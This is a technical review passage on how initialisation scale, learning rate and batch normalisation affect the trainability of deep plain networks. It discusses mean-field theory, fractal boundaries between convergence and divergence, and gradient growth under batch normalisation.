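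Biases also prevent a change in the learning rate alone from making up for a change in the initialisation scale. The signal in layer l grows by a factor of α^l, so the biases in that layer would also have to be α^l times as large, with their own SGD learning rate of α^(2l)η. Starting with zero biases doesn't help, because training soon makes them non-zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly in each step, needs a correction too. With SGD, its coefficient has to be divided by α².

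Computers can also store numbers only within a limited range. If every weight is twice its critical size, a signal that starts at 1 overflows half-precision numbers after 16 layers and single-precision numbers after 128.

Within these limits, tuning the learning rate makes up well for the initialisation scale in ReLU networks. Caesar trained 96-layer ReLU networks with five weight variances between 1.8 and 2.2, a range over which the size of the initial output varies by a factor of about 15,000. When the learning rate was tuned as well, the best variance in the search gave 70.3 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST after ten epochs, compared with 71.6 per cent for He's rule, a difference within the error. Replacing ReLU with a leaky ReLU with a tuned slope raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent. The weight scale therefore did not limit these networks, which fits Caesar's explanation that deep ReLU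 networks compress input similarities too much.

### Unequal gradients in tanh networks

Enlarging the weights of a tanh network moves it into the chaotic phase rather than simply enlarging its output, since tanh never exceeds 1. In this phase, gradients grow as they pass back from the last layer to the first. At χ₁ = 1.1, the squared gradient grows about 14,000-fold over 100 layers, so the gradient grows about 117-fold. Since the forward signal and the starting weights are the same size in every layer, a learning rate at which SGD changes the first layer's weights by 1 per cent per step changes the last layer's by less than 0.01 per cent.

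The effect of each layer's step on the output is even more uneven. To first order, it equals the change in the weights times the gradient, and with SGD that change is itself proportional to the gradient. The first layer's step therefore affects the output about 14,000 times as much as the last layer's. A learning rate small enough for the first layers is so small that the last layers hardly learn.

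Separate learning rates for each layer can correct this, but they cannot equalise both the fractional change in each layer's weights and the effect of that change on the output. If the first layer's rate is 117 times smaller than the last layer's, the weights in both layers change by the same fraction, but the first layer's change affects the output 117 times as much. Equalising the effects requires a rate 14,000 times smaller, which makes the first layer's fractional change 117 times smaller than the last layer's. Adam makes the fractional changes roughly equal without tuning, so the 117-fold difference in effects remains. Even an imperfect correction can help a great deal, as separate rates did in the normalised tanh network of Philipp and colleagues.

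In the ordered phase with non-zero biases, the imbalance reverses. At χ₁ = 0.9, the first of 100 layers has a gradient about 194 times smaller than the last layer's. Adam, or a larger learning rate for the lower layers, can restore the size of those layers' updates.

In narrow networks, gradients differ between layers even on the critical line, because of the random walk that Caesar described. For 100 tanh layers of width 64 at σ_b² = 0.05, the logarithm of the squared gradient has a standard deviation of about 2.5. The gradients at the two ends of a typical network therefore differ by a factor of around 3.5, and which end has the larger gradient varies with the random initialisation. This difference is small enough for a single learning rate to work.

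### Differences between inputs that the forward pass has lost

Correcting the size of the gradients does not restore differences between inputs. In the ordered network with χ₁ = 0.9, the distance between two inputs also shrinks 194-fold over 100 layers, while the biases keep the signal at full size. The top layers therefore receive almost the same pattern for every image, whatever the learning rate.

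Larger steps in the lower layers can push the patterns for different images apart there, but only so far. The outputs of a tanh layer lie between −1 and 1, so a difference that is already of ordinary size cannot grow 194-fold to offset the compression above it. Training therefore has to move the network out of the ordered phase by changing the weights of many layers until they compress less. In the upper layers, the gradients available for this are nearly the same for all images.

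With enough layers, rounding permanently erases the difference between inputs. At χ₁ = 0.9, the difference between two unrelated inputs falls below the rounding error of half-precision numbers after about 145 layers, and of single-precision numbers after about 316. Beyond those depths, the last layer receives exactly the same numbers for both inputs.

A small learning rate can compensate for a chaotic initialisation, but part of the network then trains slowly. An ordered initialisation with biases has a defect unrelated to the learning rate.

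### How the largest usable rate depends on depth and width

A learning rate can make up for a poor initialisation only if training is stable at that rate. The usual estimate of the largest stable rate is 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In very wide networks with a squared-error loss, this is essentially the limit of 2/λ_max from the neural tangent kernel, where λ_max is the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

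Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2023), in *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, directly measured the limit on the learning rate. They defined it as the largest constant rate at which a network at least matches a linear classifier's accuracy within ten epochs (92.5 per cent on MNIST or 34 per cent on CIFAR-10). They found it by binary search for networks with 5 to 30 layers, all initialised at He's scale and trained with SGD.

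In networks much wider than they are deep, the learning-rate limit was proportional to the product of depth and width, raised to the power of about −0.7, so doubling the depth at a fixed width divided the limit by about 1.6. This held only when the first layer was trained at a hundredth of the rate used for the other layers, or not trained at all. Networks with a low ratio of width to depth tolerated only much smaller rates, and some never matched the linear classifier.

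In the networks that Iyer and colleagues compared, the largest usable learning rate was always above 2 divided by the initial sharpness, so the initial sharpness did not set the limit. They suggest that this is because sharpness drops steeply in the first steps after He initialisation.

The starting sharpness depends strongly on the initialisation scale. For a squared-error loss, Iyer and colleagues proved that sharpness at He's scale grows on average no faster than depth times width. Halving the weight variance multiplies this bound by 2^(−L/2), because the output shrinks by that factor. A network with small weights therefore appears to allow a very large learning rate at first, but its sharpness can rise during training. They trained one architecture from both scales on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using four learning rates η. The sharpness started much higher at He's scale but ended near 2/η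 in each case, so by then it depended mainly on the learning rate rather than the initialisation.

Jelassi, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Depth Dependence of μP Learning Rates in ReLU MLPs*, derived a steeper law from a different criterion. They asked how large the learning rate can be if the pre-activations are to change by a bounded amount in the first step. Their networks start at He's scale, except for a last layer with much smaller weights, which keeps the starting output close to zero. In their calculation, each layer adds a term proportional to η²l² to the mean squared change, so the total in layer l grows as η²l³. Keeping it constant at the last layer requires

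η ∝ L^(−3/2)

independently of the width for all but the first and last layers. Jelassi and colleagues did not test this law in experiments. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) reports that the best rate in multilayer networks does seem to fall with depth. It also found that the range of nearly optimal rates widens as training goes on, until the right order of magnitude is enough. Comparisons at a shared learning rate are therefore least reliable when the runs are short.

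The next table compares these laws with the results for very wide networks and with the experiment by Huang and colleagues on the critical line. It shows how much the learning rate would have to fall as depth increases from 10 to 100 layers if each law held over that range.

| Network at the start | Criterion | Reduction from 10 to 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, He's scale (Iyer and colleagues) | Matches a linear classifier in ten epochs | 5-fold |
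| tanh, critical line (Huang and colleagues) | Fewest steps to a set test accuracy | 10-fold |
| Infinitely wide, critical line (Xiao and colleagues) | Training stays stable | About 10-fold |
| ReLU, He's scale, small last layer (Jelassi and colleagues) | Bounded change in the first step | 32-fold |
| Infinitely wide, chaotic, χ₁ = 1.1 (Xiao and colleagues) | Training stays stable | Several thousand-fold |

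The exponent differs among the critical networks, which is unsurprising given the different criteria. In all of them the learning rate falls only as a power of depth, so an ordinary search will find a good value. In the chaotic phase it falls exponentially with depth, so a search has to cover many more orders of magnitude.

### Training above the sharpness limit

Networks can train at learning rates above the usual limit because the first few steps can take them to a flatter part of the loss surface. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) studied this in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks* by setting the learning rate to c/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at initialisation, and raising c. The usual estimate is that training becomes unstable at c = 2.

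They found four kinds of behaviour. At small c, the loss and the sharpness both fall from the start. At larger c, the loss rises for a few steps while the sharpness falls, and then the loss falls too. At still larger c, both rise before they fall, and at the largest c, training diverges.

The values of c at which these changes happen depend on depth and width. In a 5-layer convolutional network with 512 channels, trained on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss, the loss first rose at c = 2.8, and the largest value without divergence was c = 17. In a 10-layer network with 128 channels, the two values were 37 and 48.5. The deeper, narrower network could train at up to 18 times the usual limit without a temporary rise in the loss.

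A two-layer linear network of width w shows how this works. Kalra and Barkeshli trained it on one example with the label zero. Let f be its output and T the sum of the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which serves as a measure of sharpness. One step of gradient descent gives

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ (1 − ηTₜ + η²fₜ²/w)

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + (ηfₜ²/w)(ηTₜ − 4)

As long as ηT is below 4, the last bracket is negative and every step makes the surface flatter. The reduction in T is proportional to f²/w, so T falls fastest when the output is large and the network narrow. In a wide network with ηT slightly above 2, each step overshoots and f grows at first. The larger f then reduces T more quickly, until ηT is below 2 and the loss starts to fall. In a narrow network, T can drop so much in the first step that the loss never rises.

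The size of the starting output also matters in deep networks. When Kalra and Barkeshli set it to zero, the value of c at which the loss first rose no longer depended on depth or width. Sharpness fell early in training when the output was large compared with the labels, and rose when it was small. This should favour networks whose weights start somewhat too large, since their large output helps flatten the loss surface.

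This effect has been measured only near the critical scale, where Kalra and Barkeshli started all their networks. Their fully connected networks were at least about 16 times as wide as deep. In the two convolutional networks above, the highest workable rates were about 9 and 24 times the usual limit. If chaotic networks can exceed their usual limit by a similar factor, early flattening could make up for a moderately sharp start, but not for 100 layers at χ₁ = 1.1, where the limit is thousands of times lower than on the critical line.

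### Why cross-entropy allows larger rates

The calculations for very wide networks use a squared-error loss, but most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which turns the outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the choice of loss changes the largest stable learning rate.

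They started from a puzzle about networks initialised at He's scale and trained with one learning rate for all layers. In theory, the rate must fall as 1/n, where n is the width, or the outputs will grow without limit as n increases. This is because the first step changes each last-layer weight in proportion to the learning rate, and the output adds up n such changes, all in the same direction. But in practice, the best rate often falls only as about 1/√n.

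With squared error, the gradient at the output is the error itself, so a large output causes a large step, which makes the output larger still. With cross-entropy, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. This difference lies between −1 and 1, so the outputs can grow without making the next step larger. Haas and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy and learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the network's width, the outputs of a very wide network diverge while its loss, gradients and hidden signals stay stable, which they call "controlled divergence". When a network is made 16 times as wide, the largest stable learning rate falls 16-fold with squared error but only 4-fold with cross-entropy.

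Haas and colleagues also tested whether early flattening could explain the large learning rates. The rate still had to fall as 1/n in a two-layer linear network with squared error and standard weights, so flattening was not enough. Experiments with fully connected networks and GPT language models, using both SGD and Adam, supported the explanation based on the loss function.

These results concern width, but the same property of cross-entropy also helps when the initialisation scale is too large. In a ReLU network without output rescaling, weights that are too large by a factor of α multiply the gradient by roughly α^(L−1) with cross-entropy and by α^(2L−1) with squared error, because the squared-error gradient also grows with the output. With 100 layers and a weight variance of 2.2 instead of 2, the learning rate must be about 107 times smaller with cross-entropy, and about 12,500 times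 smaller with squared error, to keep the relative change in the weights at the first step the same. Whether a learning-rate search finds a usable value can therefore depend on the loss function.

### Experiments that tune the rate at each scale

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 tune the learning rate separately at each initialisation scale in plain networks. Caesar's search on Fashion-MNIST is the most thorough of them. It covered eleven weight variances from 1/3 to 4 for tanh networks with zero biases, with at least seven learning rates at each variance.

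The learning rate chosen to compensate for a chaotic start fell steeply with depth. At σ_w² = 2, the best rate was 24 times smaller for 96 layers than for 32, after both two and ten epochs. Near the critical scale, at σ_w² = 1.19, it was only 3 times smaller after ten epochs. Caesar's base rate, which falls as 1/L, already includes that threefold reduction. In an infinitely wide network with χ₁ of about 1.1, the limit on the learning rate would fall by a factor of several hundred over those 64 extra layers. Finite width, early flattening and Caesar's use of the cross-entropy loss may all have contributed to the smaller reduction at σ_w² = 2.

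The lower rate prevented divergence but made training slow. Only two of the fifty 96-layer networks with σ_w² = 2 reached 80 per cent training accuracy within ten epochs, and they needed about 3,700 of the 3,900 steps. Networks on the infinite-width critical line took 784 steps on average to reach the same accuracy, partly because their first-layer weights were smaller.

Lee, Choi and Kim (2025) ran a much coarser test in *Signal Preserving Weight Initialization for Odd-Sigmoid Activations*. They trained 20-layer networks of width 512 with the activation function tanh(ax), for values of a from 0.001 to 1,000. Since tanh(aWx) depends only on the product aW, changing a changes the starting function just as multiplying the hidden weights by a would. At a = 1, Glorot's rule worked with Adam at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and He's worked from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. At a = 10 and a = 0.1, both failed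 at every rate tested.

These two values correspond to weight variances 100 times too large and 100 times too small, so the failures are no surprise. The test was also short, since one epoch on 1,000 images is only about eight steps at the batch size of 128 that Lee and colleagues normally used.

Their initialisation rule can be used to check the trade-off between scale and learning rate. It makes the weights W proportional to 1/a, so the product aW stays the same, and Adam's learning rate should then also be proportional to 1/a. For tanh, the range of working rates rose by the predicted factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁸–10⁻⁶ at a = 1,000 to 10⁻⁴–10⁻² at a = 0.1. At a = 0.001, the working rates were about ten times lower than predicted.

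In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) also chose a separate learning rate for each initialisation method, from three values spanning a factor of ten. They trained leaky ReLU networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons on MNIST, using a version of Adam. The leaky ReLU allows the same exchange as ReLU, so with zero starting biases, methods that differ only in the weight variance differ only in the size of the starting output. Comparing those methods cannot show what happens when the scale changes the relation between inputs.

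Other recent work varies both the learning rate and the initialisation scale in different kinds of model. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) maps learning rate against initial weight variance, but for a linear model after a single update. Everett tuned Adam's learning rate at each initialisation scale and depth in networks with skip connections and normalisation layers.

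A better learning rate should help least in the ordered phase with non-zero biases. Caesar's search used zero biases, so it does not cover this case. The best evidence for it still comes from Xiao and colleagues, who calculated each network's learning rate from theory and did not search for the best one.

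## Maps of the boundary between training and divergence

Since 2024, several studies have scanned training settings much more finely than Caesar did, in grids of up to 17 million runs, and marked which runs diverged. They found that the boundary between success and failure is often fractal, meaning that magnifying it keeps revealing new detail. This is weak evidence that deep networks train only very near the critical line, because most of the studies did not vary the initialisation scale, and a boundary can be fractal even if the region inside it is large.

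### A network with 272 weights

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) used a network small enough to train millions of times. It had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 neurons, one output and no biases, for a total of 272 weights (16 × 16 + 16). The baseline condition used a tanh network and 272 random inputs with random labels. Each run took 500 or 1,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on all the examples.

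Each pixel of a map represents one training run. The runs in a baseline map started from the same weights, used the same data, and differed only in the learning rates of the two weight layers. Sohl-Dickstein drew maps of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels and zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025), a run counted as converged if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting loss.

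The box dimension Δ measures how rough such a boundary is. If N(ε) is the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover it, then for small boxes

N(ε) ∝ ε^(−Δ)

Halving the side of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a smooth curve (Δ = 1) and quadruples the number needed to cover a filled area (Δ = 2). The estimated dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across six conditions: the baseline, a ReLU network, a network with no nonlinearity, training on batches of 16 examples, training on a single example, and a map with different axes.

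That last map plotted the learning rate against the mean of the starting weights, not their variance. A non-zero mean adds the same multiple of the summed inputs to every hidden neuron. The theory of the critical line assumes a mean of zero and varies σ_w², which stayed at 2 for the hidden layer of every tanh and ReLU network in these experiments.

Varying σ_w² would not have tested the claim either, because the network was too shallow. Under the 6ξ_c rule from the 2016 grid, a network with two layers of weights can train with χ₁ as low as 0.05. Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote *Deep Information Propagation*, did not present the maps as a test of that paper's conclusion.

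Some stretches of the boundary are smooth. When the hidden layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer learns, so training is a linear regression with a simple threshold for divergence. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions to magnify by hand, so the reported dimensions do not describe a typical piece of the boundary.

### Why repeated steps can produce a fractal

The Mandelbrot set is a fractal made by applying z² + c repeatedly and marking the values of c for which z stays bounded. Gradient descent also applies one function repeatedly, and *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (Liu, 2024) showed that the boundary between training and divergence can be fractal even with a single parameter.

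With the loss x² and learning rate s, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2s. Training converges if s is between 0 and 1, and s = 1 is the only boundary point. Liu added a small ripple to the loss:

f(x) = x² + ε cos(2πx/λ), with ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1

One step of gradient descent then gives

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 2s) xₖ + (2πεs/λ) sin(2πxₖ/λ)

When s is close to 1, a single step can enlarge a small difference in x almost 800-fold. Changing the learning rate by one part in a billion can therefore lead to a completely different path within about four steps.

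Below s = 1 this example cannot diverge, because the first term shrinks x and the second is bounded. Just above s = 1, x grows slowly on average, and the chaotic early steps affect how far it gets. Liu counted a run as divergent if its losses over 1,000 steps added up to more than 10¹⁶. Whether a run passed that limit depended on tiny differences in s, and the boundary points had a dimension of 0.996, where the maximum is 1 because the learning rates lie on a line. When Liu multiplied x² by a ripple instead of adding one, the dimension was 0.837, but the boundary points spanned a wider range of learning rates.

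The example also shows that a run can stay bounded and still count as a success under Liu's test without learning anything. At s = 0.4, a single step can move x by up to 5, so the loss can jump from its starting value of 1.2 to more than 20.

With an added ripple, the fractal appeared only when ε/λ² exceeded about 1/(2π²), or 0.05. At this value the loss stops being convex, meaning it no longer curves upwards everywhere. Liu concluded that non-convexity can cause fractal boundaries, but it does not always do so. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied the non-convex loss ½(u·v − y)², where u and v are vectors of weights and y is the target. They proved that the boundary between convergence and divergence is smooth, except for a set of starting points with zero volume.

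Their formula also shows how the boundary depends on the size of the starting weights. For y = 0, the largest learning rate that converges is

η* = 4/(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

so doubling the variance of the starting weights halves the largest usable rate. The boundary became fractal, with a dimension of about 1.25 in their example, when they added a penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) on large weights. Yet for y = 0 and a small enough λ, they proved that almost every start still converges at any rate below 4/(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2λ). The fractal edge therefore lies outside a region with a smooth boundary in which training is safe.

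Close to the boundary with divergence, the solution that training reaches also becomes unpredictable. Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and measured its final sharpness. At moderate learning rates η, the sharpness was close to 2/η, but at the largest workable rates it took almost any value below that.

### Scans of language models

Torkamandi extended the maps to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had two layers and 95,973 parameters and was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One axis of the maps was Adam's learning rate for the attention layers and their normalisation, and the other was its rate for all remaining parameters. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. Every run started from the same weights.

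The maps showed a stable region with an irregular border. The border's fractal dimension was between 1.96 and 1.98 at four magnifications in one part, about 1.8 in a second part, and between 1.54 and 1.58 in a third.

Torkamandi used a stricter test of convergence than Sohl-Dickstein. The final loss had to be below 0.4 times the loss at the first step, lie clearly below the early losses and vary little. This test also rejects stable runs that learned too little, such as a model that produced mostly "the" and "and". The maps therefore show both divergence and poor learning as failures. A dimension close to 2 is also hard to interpret, because an image of random black and white pixels has a dimension of 2.

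In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rates of different components of a transformer with about 50 million parameters. They too found a complicated boundary, with sudden jumps in the loss. The learning rate at which training became unstable differed between components by several orders of magnitude. Inside the boundary, however, the final loss changed in a simple way, with almost no false optima where a search that improves the settings gradually could get stuck.

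### The boundary between order and chaos

*Revisiting deep information propagation* (D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mapped the boundary between order and chaos in untrained networks as the initial weight and bias scales, σ_w and σ_b, varied. The study sent two random inputs through each network and measured the squared distance between their pre-activations at the end. The activation function was erf, which is S-shaped like tanh. With 1,000 layers of width 1,000, fully connected and convolutional networks had the same boundary, apart from small differences at low σ_b. This supports the infinite-width theory for both architectures.

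With 1,000 layers of width 100, the boundary was fractal. Its estimated dimension was about 1.85 for fully connected networks and 1.8 for convolutional ones. For gradients travelling backwards through 400 layers of width 50, it was about 1.6. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because D’Inverno and colleagues tried several thresholds for the distance and reported the largest dimension.

Caesar notes that such maps use a fixed seed, so every point has the same random numbers, scaled by different values of σ_w and σ_b. The maps therefore show the boundary for one particular draw. Averaging over many draws would blur the fine detail and leave a gradual transition around the shifted critical line that Caesar calculated.

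Caesar's random walk gives a rough idea of how wide this transition is. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the logarithm of the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 6 after 1,000 layers of width 100. Changing χ₁ by 0.6 per cent shifts the average logarithm by the same amount, so within 0.6 per cent of the boundary, the random draw matters about as much as the phase. Under the 6ξ_c rule, a 1,000-layer network is trainable over almost exactly this range of χ₁, so the uncertain zone would be as wide as the whole trainable strip, but only because the network is ten times as deep as it is wide. The zone is about a third as wide as the strip if depth and width are equal, and about a tenth as wide if the width is ten times the depth.

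D'Inverno and colleagues trained none of these networks. They say that information propagates whenever the two inputs stay apart, which includes the whole chaotic phase. But their comparison shows that a chaotic network gradually loses information about how similar the inputs were. After 10 layers, two inputs that differed by one part in 100,000 were still much closer together than two unrelated inputs, but by 1,000 layers they were about as far apart as the unrelated pair. D'Inverno and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate depth as well as an initialisation near the edge of chaos.

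### Three different boundaries

The word "trainability" can refer to any of the boundaries in these studies, but each one answers a different question.

| Boundary | Question at each point | Mapped by |
|---|---|---|
| Between order and chaos | Do two inputs become alike in the untrained network? | D’Inverno and colleagues |
| Between convergence and divergence | Does the loss stay under control during training? | Sohl-Dickstein, Liu |
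| Between useful and useless results | Is the final accuracy high enough? | Schoenholz and colleagues (training data), Caesar (test data) |

Whether a network starts in the ordered or chaotic phase does not by itself determine whether training converges or diverges. The deep chaotic networks that Xiao and colleagues trained converged, although they were useless on new images, and a network initialised on the critical line will diverge if the learning rate is too large.

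Even the network with one hidden layer had settings that were stable but performed poorly. A large learning rate for its output layer made training diverge. A large rate for its hidden layer instead saturated the tanh neurons, and the output layer kept learning from their almost frozen values. Sohl-Dickstein notes that this worsened performance without making training diverge.

Sohl-Dickstein's criterion would therefore be misleading about the ordered phase if it were used on deep networks. A network whose loss ended slightly below its starting value would count as converged, even if it gave the same answer for every image. The same network would have counted as a failure in the 2016 grid, which was based on training accuracy.

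### Rough edges and narrow regions

A fractal dimension describes the shape of an edge, not the size of the region inside it. Liu points out that the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have a box dimension of 1, although their total length is zero. He adds that boundary points confined to a very narrow range are unlikely to cause problems in practice.

In ordinary searches, the region of good settings can be large. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained three types of model with 1,024 random combinations of settings each. Among the better combinations, performance followed a smooth quadratic surface plus random noise. This pattern covered 34 per cent of the combinations for an image network, 44 per cent for a small language model and 57 per cent for a language model adapted to a new task. But all three models had skip connections and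 none of the searches varied the initialisation scale, so the result does not show how wide the good region is in a deep network without skip connections.

Sohl-Dickstein found that training is usually fastest very close to the boundary with divergence, so the boundary matters most to someone tuning for speed. Near it, a tiny change in a setting can make a fast run fail, and a setting that worked with one seed may fail with another. A slightly smaller learning rate makes failure less likely but slows training somewhat.

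The evidence that deep plain networks have a narrow range of good initialisation scales comes from much coarser grids, by Schoenholz and colleagues and by Caesar. None of these studies has made a fine map of a 100-layer plain network with σ_w² on one axis and the learning rate on the other. Such a map would show how the two limits interact, and it would need several seeds and separate records of divergence and test accuracy.

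## Batch normalisation in plain deep networks

In a plain network of about 100 layers, only a narrow range of weight variances σ_w² gives good results. Batch normalisation makes the network's starting function independent of σ_w², but it also fixes χ₁ above 1, and changing σ_w² cannot lower it.

### What batch normalisation computes

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. During training, a network processes a batch of B examples together, so each neuron has B pre-activations. Batch normalisation subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

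BN(hᵢ) = γ (hᵢ − μ)/σ + β

The trainable numbers γ and β usually start at 1 and 0. Implementations add a constant ε, typically about 10⁻⁵, to σ² to avoid dividing by zero. The networks in this section apply the activation function after batch normalisation unless stated otherwise, and most have no skip connections.

If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c, its pre-activations, their mean and their standard deviation all grow by a factor of c, so normalisation cancels the factor. It also cancels a bias, which adds the same number to every pre-activation and to the mean. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, conclude that neither σ_w² nor σ_b² affects the normalised signal. The weight variance does matter if it is so small that σ² is comparable to ε. Since each layer receives a signal of ordinary size, this happens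 only when σ_w² is around 10⁻⁵.

### Weight size as a learning-rate setting

The size of the weights still affects how fast they change. Let ℒ(w) be the loss as a function of a neuron's incoming weights. Because ℒ(cw) = ℒ(w), differentiating both sides gives

∇ℒ(cw) = (1/c) ∇ℒ(w)

Larger weights therefore have smaller gradients. A step of a given length also changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, and only the direction affects the output. Together, the two effects make the effective learning rate of SGD

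η/‖w‖²

Suppose the weight vector has length 1, the gradient has length g and the learning rate is η, so that one step changes the weights by a fraction ηg. If we double the starting weights, the gradient falls to g/2 and the step to ηg/2, which is a fraction ηg/4 of the weights' new length. Doubling the weights therefore quarters the effective learning rate, and a learning rate four times as large restores it. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, state more generally that multiplying the starting weights by C is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by C². Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, add that the effective rate is η/‖w‖ if the optimiser's step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, as is approximately true of Adam.

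In plain ReLU networks, changing the learning rate can also compensate for a change in the initial weight variance σ_w², but only if we rescale the output and the biases as well. With batch normalisation, this works for any activation function and depth without these corrections. For example, if σ_w² is reduced from 1 to 1/3, a batch-normalised tanh network needs a learning rate three times smaller, whereas a plain 32-layer tanh network would need one millions of times larger.

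### How the weights grow during training

Changing only the length of w does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along w. Each SGD step is therefore perpendicular to the weights, and by Pythagoras' theorem

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² (1 + r²)

where r is the length of the step divided by the length of the weight vector. Without weight decay, the weights can only grow, and each step divides the effective learning rate by 1 + r².

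This corrects weights that start too small. A first step ten times as long as the weight vector, for example, cuts the effective learning rate 101-fold. It doesn't correct weights that start too large, because a network that starts too slowly needs a higher effective rate, and the rate only falls. The fall is also slow. If the first step is 0.01 times as long as the weight vector, the effective rate takes about 15,000 steps to halve, assuming the gradient at unit weight length stays constant.

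Arora and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches a point with zero gradient at any fixed learning rate for the normalised weights, provided that the separate learning rate for γ and β is well chosen. The smallest gradient found in T steps falls as 1/√T, as it does with a well-tuned learning rate. However, the proof covers only smooth activation functions, and a point with zero gradient need not have a low loss. The bound also contains a constant that can grow exponentially with depth, so it does not guarantee that very deep networks train in a reasonable time.

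Weight decay counteracts the growth of the weights. According to *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), it has no regularising effect of its own in a normalised network and acts through the effective learning rate. In experiments from *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), when networks were trained without weight decay, their growing weights reduced the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. With weight decay, the rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes.

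The balance between the two forces does not depend on the starting scale. Weight decay with coefficient λ reduces ‖w‖² by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, while the gradient step increases it by a fraction r². They cancel when

r = √(2ηλ)

which is the equilibrium that *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports for a related method. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step then changes the weights by 1 per cent. But weight decay alone needs 20,000 steps to shrink oversized weights by a factor of e, so the starting scale can still matter in a short run.

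Lyle and colleagues found that a network can become worse at learning if its weights grow for too long. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then replaced the labels and continued training, 500 times in all. The network used layer normalisation, which has the same scale invariance as batch normalisation but averages over the neurons in a layer. As its weights grew, its gradients shrank and it learned later sets of labels less well. Resetting the weights to their original length after each set did not change the network's output, but it prevented the decline.

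Batch normalisation does not necessarily place the starting weights closer to a solution. Santurkar and colleagues published a lemma in 2018 stating that it does, but Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refuted it with an example using a single neuron and three data points. In their example, the starting weights are optimal without normalisation but not with it. This result is narrower than the paper's title and does not affect the argument about scale.

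### Why gradients grow at every weight variance

Batch normalisation makes each normalised value depend on every example in its batch, so Yang and colleagues had to extend the mean-field theory to track a whole batch rather than two inputs. They found that, with common activation functions, very wide networks approach a state in which every input has the same signal size and every pair of inputs has the same correlation. For ReLU and large batches, this correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32, whereas in a ReLU network without batch normalisation it tends to 1.

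For large batches, a short calculation gives the growth of the gradient. After normalisation, with γ = 1 and β = 0, a neuron's values across the batch are approximately a standard Gaussian variable z. The next layer multiplies φ(z) by its weights. Its own normalisation then removes whatever is common to all examples and rescales the rest to variance 1. Whatever σ_w² was, the effective weight variance is therefore 1/Var[φ(z)], and the formula for χ₁ becomes

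χ₁ = E[φ′(z)²] / Var[φ(z)]

For ReLU, the numerator is 1/2 and the denominator is 1/2 − 1/(2π), so

χ₁ = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467

Yang and colleagues found that, in plain deep networks with batch normalisation and large batches, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer, as if the weight variance were 2.93 instead of the critical value of 2. Over 50 layers, it grows about 200 million-fold. Growth is faster with small batches, at a factor of about 1.70 per layer for batches of 10.

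For tanh the formula gives 1.18, close to the roughly 1.19 implied by the gradients in Philipp and colleagues' normalised tanh network. No activation function gives a value below 1, because the variance of φ(z) is never larger than the mean of φ′(z)², and the two are equal only if φ is linear. Yang and colleagues similarly proved that, for finite batches, gradients grow exponentially with every activation function that leads to the symmetric state. They grow most slowly in a linear network, by a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3).

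The network also loses information in the forward direction, as it would in the chaotic phase. In large ReLU batches, differences between the correlations of pairs shrink by a factor of about 0.73 per layer. The output for an image also depends on the other images in its batch. Yang and colleagues sent two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a linear network with batch normalisation, and the two batches' outputs became less alike with depth.

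### Training fails beyond about 50 layers

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 384 with different depths and batch sizes. They measured test accuracy after 10 epochs on MNIST or 50 on CIFAR-10. Networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size. The limit was nearly the same with SGD and RMSProp, and when they calculated the normalisation from only part of each batch.

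The depth limit followed 16/ln χ₁, which is about 42 layers for ReLU and large batches. The 16 is empirical, like the 6 in the 2016 rule. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ times the batch size at every depth, so the experiment does not show whether tuning it separately for each depth would have raised the limit.

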